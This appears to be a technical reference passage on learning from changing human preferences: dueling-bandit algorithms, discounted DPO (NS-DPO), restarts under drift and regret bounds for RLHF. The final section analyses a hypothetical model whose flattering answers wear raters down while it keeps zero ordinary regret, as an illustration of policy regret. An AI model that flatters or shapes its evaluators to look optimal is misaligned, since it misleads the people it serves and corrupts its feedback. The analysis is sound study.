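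In the original case, each choice of the short or long answer costs ¼ on average. A round's regret is the average cost of its two choices, so a learner that picks these answers at least half the time has regret of at least T/8. A learner that picks the medium answer at least half the time has regret of at least T/8 in the other case. Suk and Agarwal conclude that every algorithm has regret of at least T/8 in some environment with three responses, a Condorcet winner in every round and no significant shifts. For a million rounds that is 125,000, whereas the hoped-for bound of √(KT) is about 1,700. This doesn't contradict ANACONDA's theorem, because the Condorcet winner changes in about half the rounds, which makes the theorem's bound larger than T.

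As a model of RLHF, the example sets a very demanding standard. Suppose half of a pool of raters prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and a random member casts each vote. The pool is then a stationary oracle in which every vote probability is one half. A developer who wants to satisfy the pool as a whole has no regret, whichever answer the model gives. Regret arises only because the comparator changes with the preference of the rater who casts each vote (an observation made for this reference). If the developer recorded which group each rater belonged to, a learner could tell the two tables apart.

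### Two conditions that make significant shifts trackable

The theorem no longer applies if preferences satisfy two further conditions. Let δ(a,b) = P(a,b) − ½ be the lead of a over b, and suppose that a beats b and b beats c.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires δ(a,c) to be at least as large as both δ(a,b) and δ(b,c). It can fail when two answers are easy to compare with each other but hard to compare with a third. Suppose answers A and B differ only in how they write dates, and a rater always picks A because it uses the familiar format. Answer C takes a different approach, and the rater chooses A over C 51% of the time, and B over C equally often. δ(A,C) is therefore 0.01, but strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least 0.5.

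The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires δ(a,c) to be at most δ(a,b) + δ(b,c). It fails for the short, medium and long answers because two barely noticeable differences add up to an obvious one. It also fails in a milder version of this example, where short beats medium and medium beats long 51% of the time each, because the inequality then allows short to beat long at most 52% of the time.

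Suk and Agarwal show that both conditions are necessary. The length example satisfies transitivity but not the triangle inequality. A second pair of tables satisfies the triangle inequality but not transitivity, and this pair matches the date example if the familiar format changes at random from vote to vote.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. Kleine Buening and Saha state that so does any model that turns reward differences into vote probabilities through a symmetric increasing curve. However, the triangle inequality also limits how steeply the curve can rise. The logistic curve satisfies the inequality because it flattens as the reward difference grows, but a curve that stays nearly flat until the difference is large enough for raters to notice does not (an argument made for this reference).

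The conditions help because the learner never knows the current winner and has to measure the others against a stand-in b. Together they imply

$$\delta(a^*,c)\le 2\,\delta(a^*,b)+\delta(b,c).$$

Even when the stand-in is nearly as good as the winner, it works only if any response that does badly against the winner also does badly against the stand-in. The length example doesn't meet this requirement. The medium answer is nearly as good as the short one, but duels against the medium answer don't show how badly the long answer does against the short one.

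METASWIFT, the algorithm of Suk and Agarwal, puts such a stand-in on one side of every duel and a random response still in play on the other. It replaces the stand-in when another response has accumulated a large enough lead over the recent stand-ins, and it uses replays like ANACONDA's. ANACONDA spreads its votes over all pairs, of which there are about K², whereas METASWIFT needs only K comparisons with the stand-in. If there are L̃ significant shifts, its expected dynamic regret is at most

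$$C_0\,\log^3(T)\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}.$$

The same algorithm also has a regret bound of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V measures only changes in the winner's vote probabilities. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the V_T bound for DEX3.S, but this algorithm does not need V_T as an input.

### What the detectors do in practice

Suk and Agarwal simulated ten ranked responses for 50,000 rounds. Each response beat the one just below it two thirds of the time, and they shuffled the ranking each time preferences changed. The table gives the average dynamic regret over 50 runs.

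| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering, which assumes fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

When preferences stayed fixed, METASWIFT had about 22 times the regret of Interleaved Filtering. With four changes, it had less than a quarter.

These results depended on elimination thresholds that the researchers chose by trial on similar simulated problems. The thresholds in the theorems are much more cautious. Even if the unspecified constant in ANACONDA's rule were 1, ANACONDA would need about 477,000 rounds to detect a 70% preference among ten responses in a million-round run. METASWIFT would need about 48,000 (calculated for this reference).

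Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found the same problem in MASTER, a general method for bandits and reinforcement learning that also runs copies of a base algorithm at random times. They prove that MASTER's change tests can't be triggered in runs shorter than 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion in a bandit with two options, whereas Meta's Llama 2 campaign collected little more than a million comparisons. In their simulations, methods based on standard statistical tests for abrupt changes consistently did better than MASTER. Their proof doesn't cover ANACONDA or METASWIFT, but it shows that a method can have an optimal growth rate for regret even if its tests never detect a change in a run of realistic length.

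### Borda winners always exist but cost more to find

The *Borda score* of a response is its average chance of beating each of the others:

$$b_t(i)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P_t(i,j).$$

Some response always has the highest Borda score, even when preferences form a cycle, but it need not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.55, but B scores 0.70 because it beats C so often.

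Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against the response with the highest total Borda score over the run. For any sequence of preference tables fixed in advance, their algorithm has expected regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K is the number of responses and T the number of rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). Static regret measured by head-to-head wins grows only like √(KT). Ignoring constants, ten responses and a million rounds give regret of about 21,500 for Borda scores and 3,200 for head-to-head wins. Reducing average regret to 0.01 takes 10 million comparisons for Borda scores and 100,000 for head-to-head wins (figures calculated for this reference).

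The difference comes from the duels the learner needs. Two excellent responses may tie with each other and differ only in how often they beat poor ones. To find the one with the higher Borda score, the learner has to keep showing raters poor responses, and each time it does so adds a fixed amount of regret. If it runs n duels between random pairs, it learns each score to within about √(K/n). Total regret is then about n + T√(K/n), which is smallest when n is near K^(1/3)T^(2/3) (derived for this reference). Regret remains high even in the easier case where one response's running average Borda score always leads by at least Δ. Saha and colleagues show that it is then of order K/Δ², compared with K/Δ for ordinary bandits. With K = 10 and Δ = 0.05, these are 4,000 and 200, ignoring logarithms.

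Borda scores have an advantage when preferences change because the learner can estimate them by drawing opponents at random, so it does not need to find a reliable stand-in. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives an algorithm, METABOSSE, that tracks changing Borda winners without knowing how often they change. It needs no Condorcet winner, transitivity or triangle inequality. Its regret bound is of order (S̃_B·K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), where S̃_B is the number of stretches between significant changes of Borda winner, and no algorithm can improve this growth rate.

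#### Weighted Borda scores

The same paper generalises the score by giving each opponent j a weight w(j):

$$b_t(i,w)=\sum_j w(j)\,P_t(i,j).$$

Equal weights give the Borda score, except that each response is also compared with itself, which adds a harmless tie. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the shortfall in the weighted score equals ordinary dueling regret. If the weights are the reference model's probabilities, the weighted score is the win rate against that model (this report's own observation).

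METABOSSE can therefore also track Condorcet winners. The right place to put the weight is unknown, so METABOSSE estimates scores against every possible opponent. The proof assumes that, in each round, some response does at least as well as all the others against every opponent, but it allows cycles among the other responses. The V_T bound for DEX3.S turned out to need the same condition.

The length example satisfies this condition, so METABOSSE needs a stricter count of changes to avoid contradicting the impossibility theorem. A response counts as an approximate winner only if it does nearly as well as the true winner against every opponent. The medium answer doesn't qualify because it beats the long answer about half the time, while the short answer always beats the long one. Under this definition, the count rises about once every 72 rounds and the bound grows in proportion to T, as the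 theorem requires (calculated for this reference).

In the table, S is the number of stretches between changes, and the definition of a change differs between algorithms. The last column gives values calculated for this reference with ten responses, a million rounds and S = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Target | Condition in every round | Needs S? | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
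| DEX3.S | One response per stretch | None | Yes | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| ANACONDA | Condorcet winner | A Condorcet winner exists | No | K√(ST) | 31,600 |
| METASWIFT | Condorcet winner | Transitivity and triangle inequality | No | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| METABOSSE | Condorcet winner | One response does best against every opponent | No | K^(2/3)S^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 100,000 |
| METABOSSE | Borda winner | None | No | (SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 46,400 |

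### Algorithms for both stable and changing preferences

Other algorithms are designed for low static regret whether or not preferences change, and for much lower regret if they don't. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* gives one such algorithm for Condorcet winners and another for Borda winners. The first, which builds on Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, assumes that the same response is the Condorcet winner in every round, so only its margins of victory and the preferences among other responses can change.

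The Borda algorithm, SA-MiDEX, first assumes that preferences are stable. It compares all pairs in turn, then eliminates responses with low scores. With ten responses and a billion rounds in total, the first stage takes about 32,000 rounds. The algorithm also compares random pairs occasionally, and if the votes differ too much from the early estimates, it switches permanently to a slower method like that of Saha and colleagues. If preferences are stable, the paper gives regret of order K²log(KT), plus a term of order K·log(KT)/Δ² for each response that trails by Δ. For arbitrary preferences, it gives about K√(T log KT) + K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

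The second bound doesn't appear to hold for the algorithm as printed. Suppose response A leads every other response by at least 0.3 in Borda score for the first half of a billion-round run, and B leads A by 0.4 in the second half. By the midpoint, the algorithm has eliminated every response except A, and it compares A with itself except in random checks. It makes about 141 checks in the second half, spread over 100 possible pairs, but the alarm goes off only if the discrepancy on a single pair exceeds 26 votes. The algorithm therefore keeps A, and its static regret against B is about 50 million, or 5% of T, instead of a few million (an argument made for this reference). More frequent checks would detect the change but would raise regret when preferences are stable.

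### What happens when preferences form a cycle

Nash learning allows preference cycles, but ANACONDA treats them as changes in preferences. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a clear margin. Because every response loses to another, replays eventually eliminate all three and the algorithm starts a new episode, although no rater has changed their mind. This can happen repeatedly (an argument made for this reference).

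If S is known, DEX3.S can handle cycles in the sense that its comparator can be the von Neumann winner of each stretch. Saha and Gupta note that the comparator may be a different random mixture in each stretch. If S is unknown, the problem is open. Suk and Agarwal call tracking changing von Neumann winners a challenging direction for future work, and Kleine Buening and Saha ask what the right comparator would be when there is no Condorcet winner.

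The choice of comparator matters because the von Neumann winner can be too easy to match. In the cycle, it only ties with each response, so a learner that always answers A has zero regret against it, even though C beats that learner two thirds of the time. The learner's Borda regret is also zero, because all three responses have a score of one half. Of the three measures, only the duality gap is positive (calculated for this reference). The algorithm of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues for changing games bounds that gap without knowing how much the game will change, but it needs exact win rates instead of votes.

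## Can these methods be carried over to language models?

The dueling-bandit bounds grow with K, the number of responses to choose from. For a language model, K is the number of possible texts. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10^450 different responses of 100 tokens, so a bound of order √(KT) exceeds the largest possible regret in any run (calculated for this reference). The bounds also don't account for prompts, and a separate learner for each prompt would rarely see its prompt twice.

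Dudík and colleagues proposed sparring-EXP4, an algorithm that does use prompts. Two learners duel, as in DEX3.P, but each keeps a weight for every policy in a class rather than for every response. After a vote, a learner raises the weights of policies that were likely to choose the winning response. For a class of N policies, static regret is of order √(KT log N), even if preferences change every round. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, but each learner has to store and update N weights. Even a policy with ten 16-bit parameters has about 10^48 possible settings, and each setting in the class would need its own weight.

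The usual way around K is to assume that responses share features:

$$r_t(x,a)=\theta_t^{\top}\varphi(x,a),\qquad P_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|_2.$$

Here φ(x,a) lists d known numerical features of a prompt and response, and θ_t holds the weights that raters give them in round t. A vote on one prompt then gives information about all the others, so bounds can depend on d instead of K. The *path length* P_T replaces V_T. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that V_T is at most P_T/2 (derived for this reference).

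### Forgetting old votes at a fixed rate

A learner can forget old votes gradually or all at once. *Discounting* multiplies the weight of every old vote by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each new round. With γ = 0.999, a vote loses half its weight in about 700 rounds, and the fit is about as noisy as one based on 2,000 equally weighted votes (calculated for this reference). A *sliding window* keeps the latest votes at full weight and drops the rest. *Restarts* discard all earlier votes at regular intervals.

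*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) analyses discounting for linear bandits, where the learner picks one option and sees a noisy score, and for generalised linear bandits, where the expected score passes through a curve such as the logistic. In both cases the bound on dynamic regret is of order d^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4)·T^(3/4). The earlier bound for discounting in generalised linear bandits grew like P_T^(1/5)·T^(4/5). With a path length P_T of 10 and T of a million rounds, and leaving out d, the bound falls from 100,000 to 56,000 (calculated for this reference).

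As in XPO's bound, the flatness of the logistic curve at large reward differences adds a factor, which for yes-or-no feedback is one over the square root of the curve's smallest slope. This factor is about 4.7 if rewards can differ by up to 3, and about 148 if they can differ by up to 10 (calculated for this reference).

### Treating drift as a wrong model

Windows, discounting and restarts once seemed to achieve a better rate, P_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3), but the proofs had a gap, and the repaired versions only give regret that grows with the 3/4 power of T. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026) recover the better rate in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*. They divide the run into blocks of Δ rounds, restart the learner at the start of each block, and treat the weights at that point as the true weights for the whole block. The linear model is then slightly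 wrong in later rounds, with an error of at most the path length within the block, again assuming feature vectors no longer than 1.

Algorithms already exist for linear models that are wrong by up to ε. Over n rounds, their regret is of order √n + nε, leaving out d. Adding up the blocks gives

$$\frac{T}{\Delta}\sqrt{\Delta}+\Delta P_T=\frac{T}{\sqrt{\Delta}}+\Delta P_T.$$

As in the V_T bound for duels, the best length balances the two terms. Here that length is Δ = (T/P_T)^(2/3), which is about 2,150 rounds when T is one million and the path length P_T is 10. The total is then of order P_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

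This argument works well for prompts because the set of available options can change every round. The comparator is the best option for each round's weights, so the best response can change with the prompt even when raters haven't changed their minds.

One version of the result depends on K only through (1 + log K)^(5/6), which is about 330 for 10^450 responses (calculated for this reference). Another version doesn't depend on K at all. So an enormous number of responses doesn't necessarily make learning hard in principle. The difficulty is computational, because in every round one algorithm calculates an uncertainty bonus for each available response, and the other optimises a probability distribution over all of them.

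Hu and colleagues' bound without K also grows with the number of features d, like d^(5/6). A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 features in its last layer, which makes that factor 1,024. With a path length P_T of 10, the bound then falls below one unit of regret per round only after about 10 billion rounds (calculated for this reference, ignoring constants). The learner must also know P_T in advance or use a second layer of learning to search for a suitable block length, which weakens the bound.

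Both analyses concern a learner that picks one option and observes its score. Votes could be put in this form by treating the difference between two responses' features as the option and the vote as its score. But the learner would then maximise how often the first response wins, which it could do by choosing very bad second responses. Drawing the second response from the reference model, as Wu and colleagues do, prevents this. Regret then measures win rate against the reference model, not the KL-regularised objective (an observation made for this reference).

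### Restarting only when votes change

Regular restarts waste data whenever preferences are stable. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, restart only after a statistical test finds a change. Their method, DAL, can wrap around any bandit algorithm designed for fixed preferences:

1. Now and then, DAL tries each option in a small set of probes, whatever the learner would prefer.
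2. For each probe, it compares the average result before and after every possible date of change.
3. If some difference is too large to be chance, it resets the learner and clears the histories.

In a linear or generalised linear model, d probes with linearly independent features are enough to detect a change in the weights, because any change affects at least one probe. For RLHF, the probes would be a fixed set of comparisons that raters judge repeatedly. A developer would need the same data to measure drift. Without shared features, DAL has to monitor every prompt-response pair, and its bound grows with the number of responses.

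After N changes, the bound for linear and generalised linear models is of order d√(NT), provided that each change is large enough to detect and the changes are far enough apart. DAL doesn't require the number of changes in advance, but its theorem requires very long runs. With ten probes and a million rounds, the prescribed schedule leaves about 1.2 million rounds between sets of probes, so the run ends before the second set (calculated for this reference). In experiments with a finite set of options, Gerogiannis and colleagues also monitored the learner's ordinary observations, which often reveals a change sooner.

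They have no theorem for gradual drift, only simulations in which the weights took a random step each round. With yes-or-no feedback and the smallest steps, the discounting method of Wang and colleagues had 3.4 times DAL's regret, even though it was given the true amount of variation. With large steps, discounting did better. This is plausibly because a slowly drifting oracle is nearly stationary for long stretches, so a learner that keeps its data has an advantage until the accumulated change becomes noticeable.

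Gerogiannis and colleagues also report that an error invalidates the published regret proof for MASTER, the general method whose tests were already too insensitive for realistic runs. Both Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues still cite its bounds as optimal or nearly optimal.

The table gives the bounds for a million rounds, with either a path length of 10 or ten changes. The example values were calculated for this reference and leave out d, constants and logarithms.

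| Method | Kind of change | What it must know | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting (Wang and colleagues) | Any, within a known path length | P_T | d^(3/4)·P_T^(1/4)·T^(3/4) | 56,000 |
| Restarts in blocks (Hu and colleagues) | Any, within a known path length | P_T | d^(5/6)·P_T^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Change detection (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | Abrupt, detectable and well separated | Neither the number nor the dates of changes | d√(NT) | 3,200 |

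### NS-DPO: discounting inside DPO

Language-model training avoids the computational problem by adjusting a network's weights step by step, without scoring every possible response. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add discounting to this kind of training. Their method, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, assumes a *dynamic Bradley–Terry model*, in which the reward also depends on the time step t:

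$$\mathbb{P}_t(a\succ a'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a,t)-r(x,a',t)\big).$$

A time step here is a period of data collection, such as a week, and can contain many votes. The dataset covers steps 1 to T−1, and the developer wants a policy for the present, step T. NS-DPO minimises the usual DPO loss with a discount on each vote:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+|x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^-|x_i)}\Big).$$

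Votes from the latest step have weight 1, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The method needs a date for each vote, but no extra model and hardly any extra computation.

#### The guarantee

Son and colleagues analyse *log-linear* policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of d features, up to normalisation. The main assumptions are these:

- The best policy's weights move by at most B_T in total, and the developer knows B_T.
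- Responses from the reference model vary in every feature direction.
- Every time step contributes at least some minimum number of votes and at most some maximum, so the total number of votes, n, grows in proportion to T.

They set the discount to

$$\gamma=1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}.$$

More drift shortens the memory, and more features lengthen it because there is more to estimate. For n votes, they give a bound of order

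$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

on the expected reward that the trained policy loses, under the raters' current preferences, relative to the best KL-regularised policy for those preferences. This is the guarantee a developer needs before deployment, since it concerns the final policy and today's raters instead of an average over the run.

Comparable bounds for a fixed reward shrink like n^(−1/2). Based on the exponent alone, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons with a fixed reward and 10,000 with NS-DPO. Halving the error takes 4 times as many comparisons with a fixed reward and 16 times as many with NS-DPO. These figures apply when B_T stays constant as the dataset grows. If raters keep drifting at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets worse with more data (calculated for this reference).

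The proof separates *learning error*, which comes from noisy votes, from *tracking error*, which comes from votes cast under old preferences. With d and B_T fixed, the chosen γ gives the learner an effective memory of about √T steps. The noise in an average over √T steps is of order T^(−1/4), which explains the exponent. But if the drift is spread evenly, preferences move by only about B_T/√T over those steps, much less than the noise. A heuristic calculation made for this reference suggests that a longer memory, of about T^(2/3) steps, would balance the two errors at n^(−1/3), so an error of 0.1 would take about 1,000 comparisons.

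#### Late changes

With B_T fixed, the bound tends to zero as the number of votes grows, but it can't hold for every pattern of drift that the assumptions allow. If raters change their minds just after the last recorded vote, the dataset is the same as if they hadn't. Every method must therefore do badly in at least one of these two cases, however many votes it has.

The mistake is in the part of the proof that bounds tracking error, which in effect averages the harm from a change over all the dates when it could have happened. This averaging is valid for evenly spread drift but not for a change near the end. A jump becomes harmless only when it is several memory lengths old (an argument made for this reference).

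#### The experiments

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on four kinds of simulated drift, each with 100 time steps. They used a small log-linear model for the first and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for the other three. They measured *reward accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs that the trained policy ranks in the same order as the current preferences.

| Data | Simulated change | Training votes | Result for NS-DPO |
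|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: 16 responses, 8 features | Weights rotate during the middle third | 2,000 | Over 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; ordinary DPO did worst |
| UltraFeedback, a set of general prompts | Labels switch from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | Stayed above 50% even when every label reversed |
| GlobalOpinionQA, an international opinion survey | US opinions turn gradually into German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | 10,000 | Over 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time |
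| Helpful–harmless dialogues | Labels switch from a helpfulness score to a safety score, abruptly or gradually | 15,000 | More than 10 points ahead of DPO under gradual change |

In the experiments with abrupt changes, NS-DPO's lead over DPO reached 20 percentage points when the change was late and affected most labels. NS-DPO does better here because it gives recent labels more weight. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the labels come after it, but with the γ of 0.95 that Son and colleagues used on UltraFeedback, they carry 65% of the total weight (calculated for this reference). DPO weights all labels equally, so it still learns mainly from the old ones.

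Discounting at this rate makes the fit about as noisy as one based on 39 equally weighted steps instead of 100 (calculated for this reference). NS-DPO still matched DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift, so the extra noise did little harm there.

In the synthetic test, a sliding window reached similar accuracy but took more training steps, even when its length matched the stable final third of the data. A window that extended into the period of change did worse. On the opinion data, writing the time step into each prompt, so that one fixed model could represent changing preferences, gave no meaningful improvement over DPO. The test prompts carried a time step that had never appeared in training, which may have made it hard for the model to use.

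These results show that discounting can work when many preferences reverse, but they are weaker evidence about real raters. In the UltraFeedback tests, between 50% and 100% of pairs changed label, and the two methods performed alike when the share was 70% or less. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, choices between fixed models showed no clear average trend. In the helpful–harmless experiments with abrupt changes, Son and colleagues used the known date of the change to set γ. Reward accuracy measures how well a policy ranks given responses, not the quality of the responses it generates.

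Both the theory and the experiments are offline, meaning the dataset is complete before training starts. Son and colleagues write that the method could extend to online data but leave this to future work. Discounting older data online would lose coverage, as fitting only the latest batch does.

### Can the logarithmic rates be rescued?

The linear-bandit bounds don't use KL regularisation. With it, regret depends on the square of the reward error, so slow drift should add much less regret. A heuristic calculation made for this reference, not a published theorem, gives an estimate of the reduction.

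Let V be the sum over rounds of the largest change in any response's reward. Suppose that the drift is evenly spread and the learner starts afresh every L rounds. With a fixed reward, regret within a block grows only like (1/β)·log L, as Zhao and colleagues proved for numerical scores. Leaving out the logarithm and the size of the reward class, the T/L blocks contribute T/(βL). Within a block the reward moves by VL/T, which adds at most about (VL/T)²/β to the regret in each round. The total is

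$$\frac1\beta\left[\frac{T}{L}+T\Big(\frac{VL}{T}\Big)^2\right].$$

The two terms balance at L = (T/V)^(2/3), where

$$\mathrm{DR}_T\approx\frac1\beta\,T^{1/3}V^{2/3}.$$

This again treats drift as a wrong model, with the squared penalty that Hong and colleagues proved for a misspecified reward. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, V = 10 and β = 0.1, the formula gives about 4,600, compared with 21,500 for the rate without regularisation, V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). At β = 0.01 the formula gives about 46,000, which is worse than the unregularised rate. KL regularisation helps only if β is larger than (V/T)^(1/3).

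Regret stays logarithmic only if drift is tiny. With T rounds and total drift V, the term T^(1/3)·V^(2/3) stays near 1 when V is about 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million rounds. That much drift moves an evenly split vote by 0.025 percentage points over the whole run.

Restarting also adds more regret when the reward model is large. If the regret of learning the reward once is D/β instead of 1/β, the total regret rises by a factor of D^(2/3). For evenly spread drift, restarting then gives lower regret than pooling only if V exceeds roughly 6√(D/T). In a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.006 for D = 1 and 0.2 for D = 1,000. A developer with a large model and mild drift may therefore get lower regret by keeping all the votes.

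A better algorithm could not fully remove this limitation. For K options with a fixed reward, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order (K/β)·log T when regularisation is strong enough, and gives an algorithm whose regret is within a factor of log T of this bound. The paper leaves the case of rewards chosen by an adversary open.

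#### When drift comes in bursts

Fixed-length restarts do worse if the same total change comes in a few large jumps. A jump of size 1 can add about L/β to the regret before the next restart, so the total regret becomes (T/L + VL)/β. Even with the best L, this is of order √(TV)/β, or about 32,000 in the example with β = 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

Better-placed restarts would avoid this. If a learner restarts as soon as the reward has moved by 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds since the last restart, each stretch between restarts adds about 1/β to the regret, ignoring the logarithm. By Hölder's inequality, the number of stretches is at most of order T^(1/3)·V^(2/3), plus one, however the drift is distributed (derived for this reference). The rate therefore doesn't require the drift to be spread evenly, but the learner would have to know when to restart.

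A developer who knows when preferences change abruptly can restart the algorithm at each change, as in the dueling bandit. With S stretches of fixed preferences, regret is then at most about S·(D/β)·log T, which still grows logarithmically in T if there are few changes. For ten stretches in a million rounds, with D = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 1,400 (calculated for this reference).

#### The same exponents for curved losses

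Results with these exponents have been proved in online convex optimisation, where the learner picks a point each round and then sees the slope of that round's loss function. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, summarise the best possible rates. For general convex losses, dynamic regret is of order √(T·P_T), where P_T is the path length of the comparator. For losses with enough curvature, it is of order T^(1/3)·P_T^(2/3), even if the drift is uneven. For a million rounds and a path length of 10, these are about 3,200 and 460, leaving out the dimension (calculated for this reference). The KL penalty adds similar curvature to the RLHF objective.

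Wang, Zhao and Zhou show that, on general domains, a learner with low static regret on every interval does not always track a moving comparator well. In one example with curved losses, a learner has the best possible regret on every interval, but its dynamic regret grows like P_T^(3/5)·T^(2/5), about 1,000 for the same numbers. They restore the optimal rate with a wrapper that runs the interval learner on a larger domain with modified losses.

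Votes give less information than slopes. When the learner sees a slope every round, it can run many copies started in different rounds, train them all on the same feedback, and give more weight to whichever copy is doing best. In a bandit problem, each copy may need votes on different responses. Greedy sampling might ease this because samples from the reference model are informative about every candidate policy, though the factor of e^(1/β) would remain. This possibility is suggested here and has not been proved.

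### Is there a theorem for online RLHF?

A search of 2026 publications found no theorem that bounds dynamic regret for online RLHF when preferences come from a changing oracle. The search was brief and did not cover contextual dueling bandits under drift, so a closely related result may exist.

Several papers study closely related problems. Shi and colleagues study online votes that deviate from an ideal and name calibration drift as a cause, but their comparator stays fixed. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) protects a policy against any oracle whose vote probabilities lie within a set distance of a nominal oracle's. This limits the damage from a small shift but doesn't help the policy follow a large one.

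"Time-varying" can also refer to the training method. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play on a preference game that the trainer changes between rounds according to a plan. Its preference model combines a reward, which ranks responses consistently, with a component that can represent cycles. Training starts mainly with the reward, the easier component, and phases in the cyclic one. The aim is still the Nash policy of one final, fixed game.

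Other papers use a moving comparator but do not cover learning from votes on pairs of responses. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) bounds dynamic regret for a system that recommends items to users whose tastes drift. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents in changing environments, has the closest objective. Its theorem compares the agent in each episode with the best KL-regularised policy for that episode, which is the kind of target online RLHF would need. With a well-chosen window, average regret tends to zero if total variation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. But this condition treats the numbers of states and actions as constants, and both are extremely large in a language model.

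## What if the model's own answers change the raters?

Dynamic regret takes each round's preferences as given. This is reasonable if raters change for outside reasons, such as new instructions. But raters may also tire of a style that the model overuses, or expect more after months of good answers. A different policy would then have led to different preferences, which dynamic regret does not account for.

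### A style that raters tire of

Suppose a model can answer in a candid style, C, or a flattering style, F, and raters approve or disapprove of each answer. At first they approve of 50% of C answers and 60% of F answers. After 100 rounds of F they grow tired of the model, and their approval falls to 20% for C and 30% for F. Raters who see only C keep their original approval rates.

Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always uses F collects 100 × 0.6 + 9,900 × 0.3 = 3,030 approvals on average. The same raters would have given C 2,030. F was the better choice in every round, so the learner has no static or dynamic regret. Yet a learner that always used C would have collected 5,000 approvals. All figures in this example were calculated for this reference.

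| Learner | Total approval | Ordinary regret, static or dynamic | Shortfall against the best style used throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always F | 3,030 | 0 | 1,970 |

The worse learner has lower ordinary regret. F scores 0.1 more than C whether or not raters are weary, so each round of C adds 0.1 to ordinary regret. To keep ordinary regret below √T, which is 100 here, an algorithm must use C in fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds.

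Comparisons wouldn't show the fall in approval at all. If the approval rates are the rewards in a Bradley–Terry model, F beats C 52.5% of the time both before and after raters grow weary, because both rewards fall by 0.3. S and V_T are zero, so the oracle counts as stationary, the theorems for a fixed oracle apply, and F is still the correct winner. The fall would show up only in absolute ratings, such as "both are bad" votes. Those votes became more common on Chatbot Arena, but the data don't show whether the models' answers caused the rise.

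### Policy regret

The 1,970 in the table is the learner's *policy regret*, a measure that Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced for this kind of problem. Let u_t(a₁,…,a_t) be the expected approval in round t, which may depend on every answer so far. Then

$$\text{ordinary regret}=\max_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big],$$

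$$\text{policy regret}=\max_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(y,\dots,y)-u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

Ordinary regret evaluates the comparator y using the raters that the learner's answers produced, while policy regret uses the raters that y itself would have produced. If past answers have no effect on raters, the two regrets are equal. Otherwise, as Arora and colleagues point out, an algorithm can keep its ordinary regret low by lowering the comparator's score. The flattering learner does this when it lowers raters' approval of C.

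*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that low ordinary regret is still useful when a model changes the data used to judge it. If a learner has low regret, a random choice among the models it used is nearly *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would have done much better on the data that these models produced. The theorem needs no assumption about how people respond. But a stable model need not be *performatively optimal*, meaning best once its own effect on the data is counted. In the example, always using F is stable, but always using C is optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for performative reinforcement learning repeatedly retrain the policy and aim only for a stable one.

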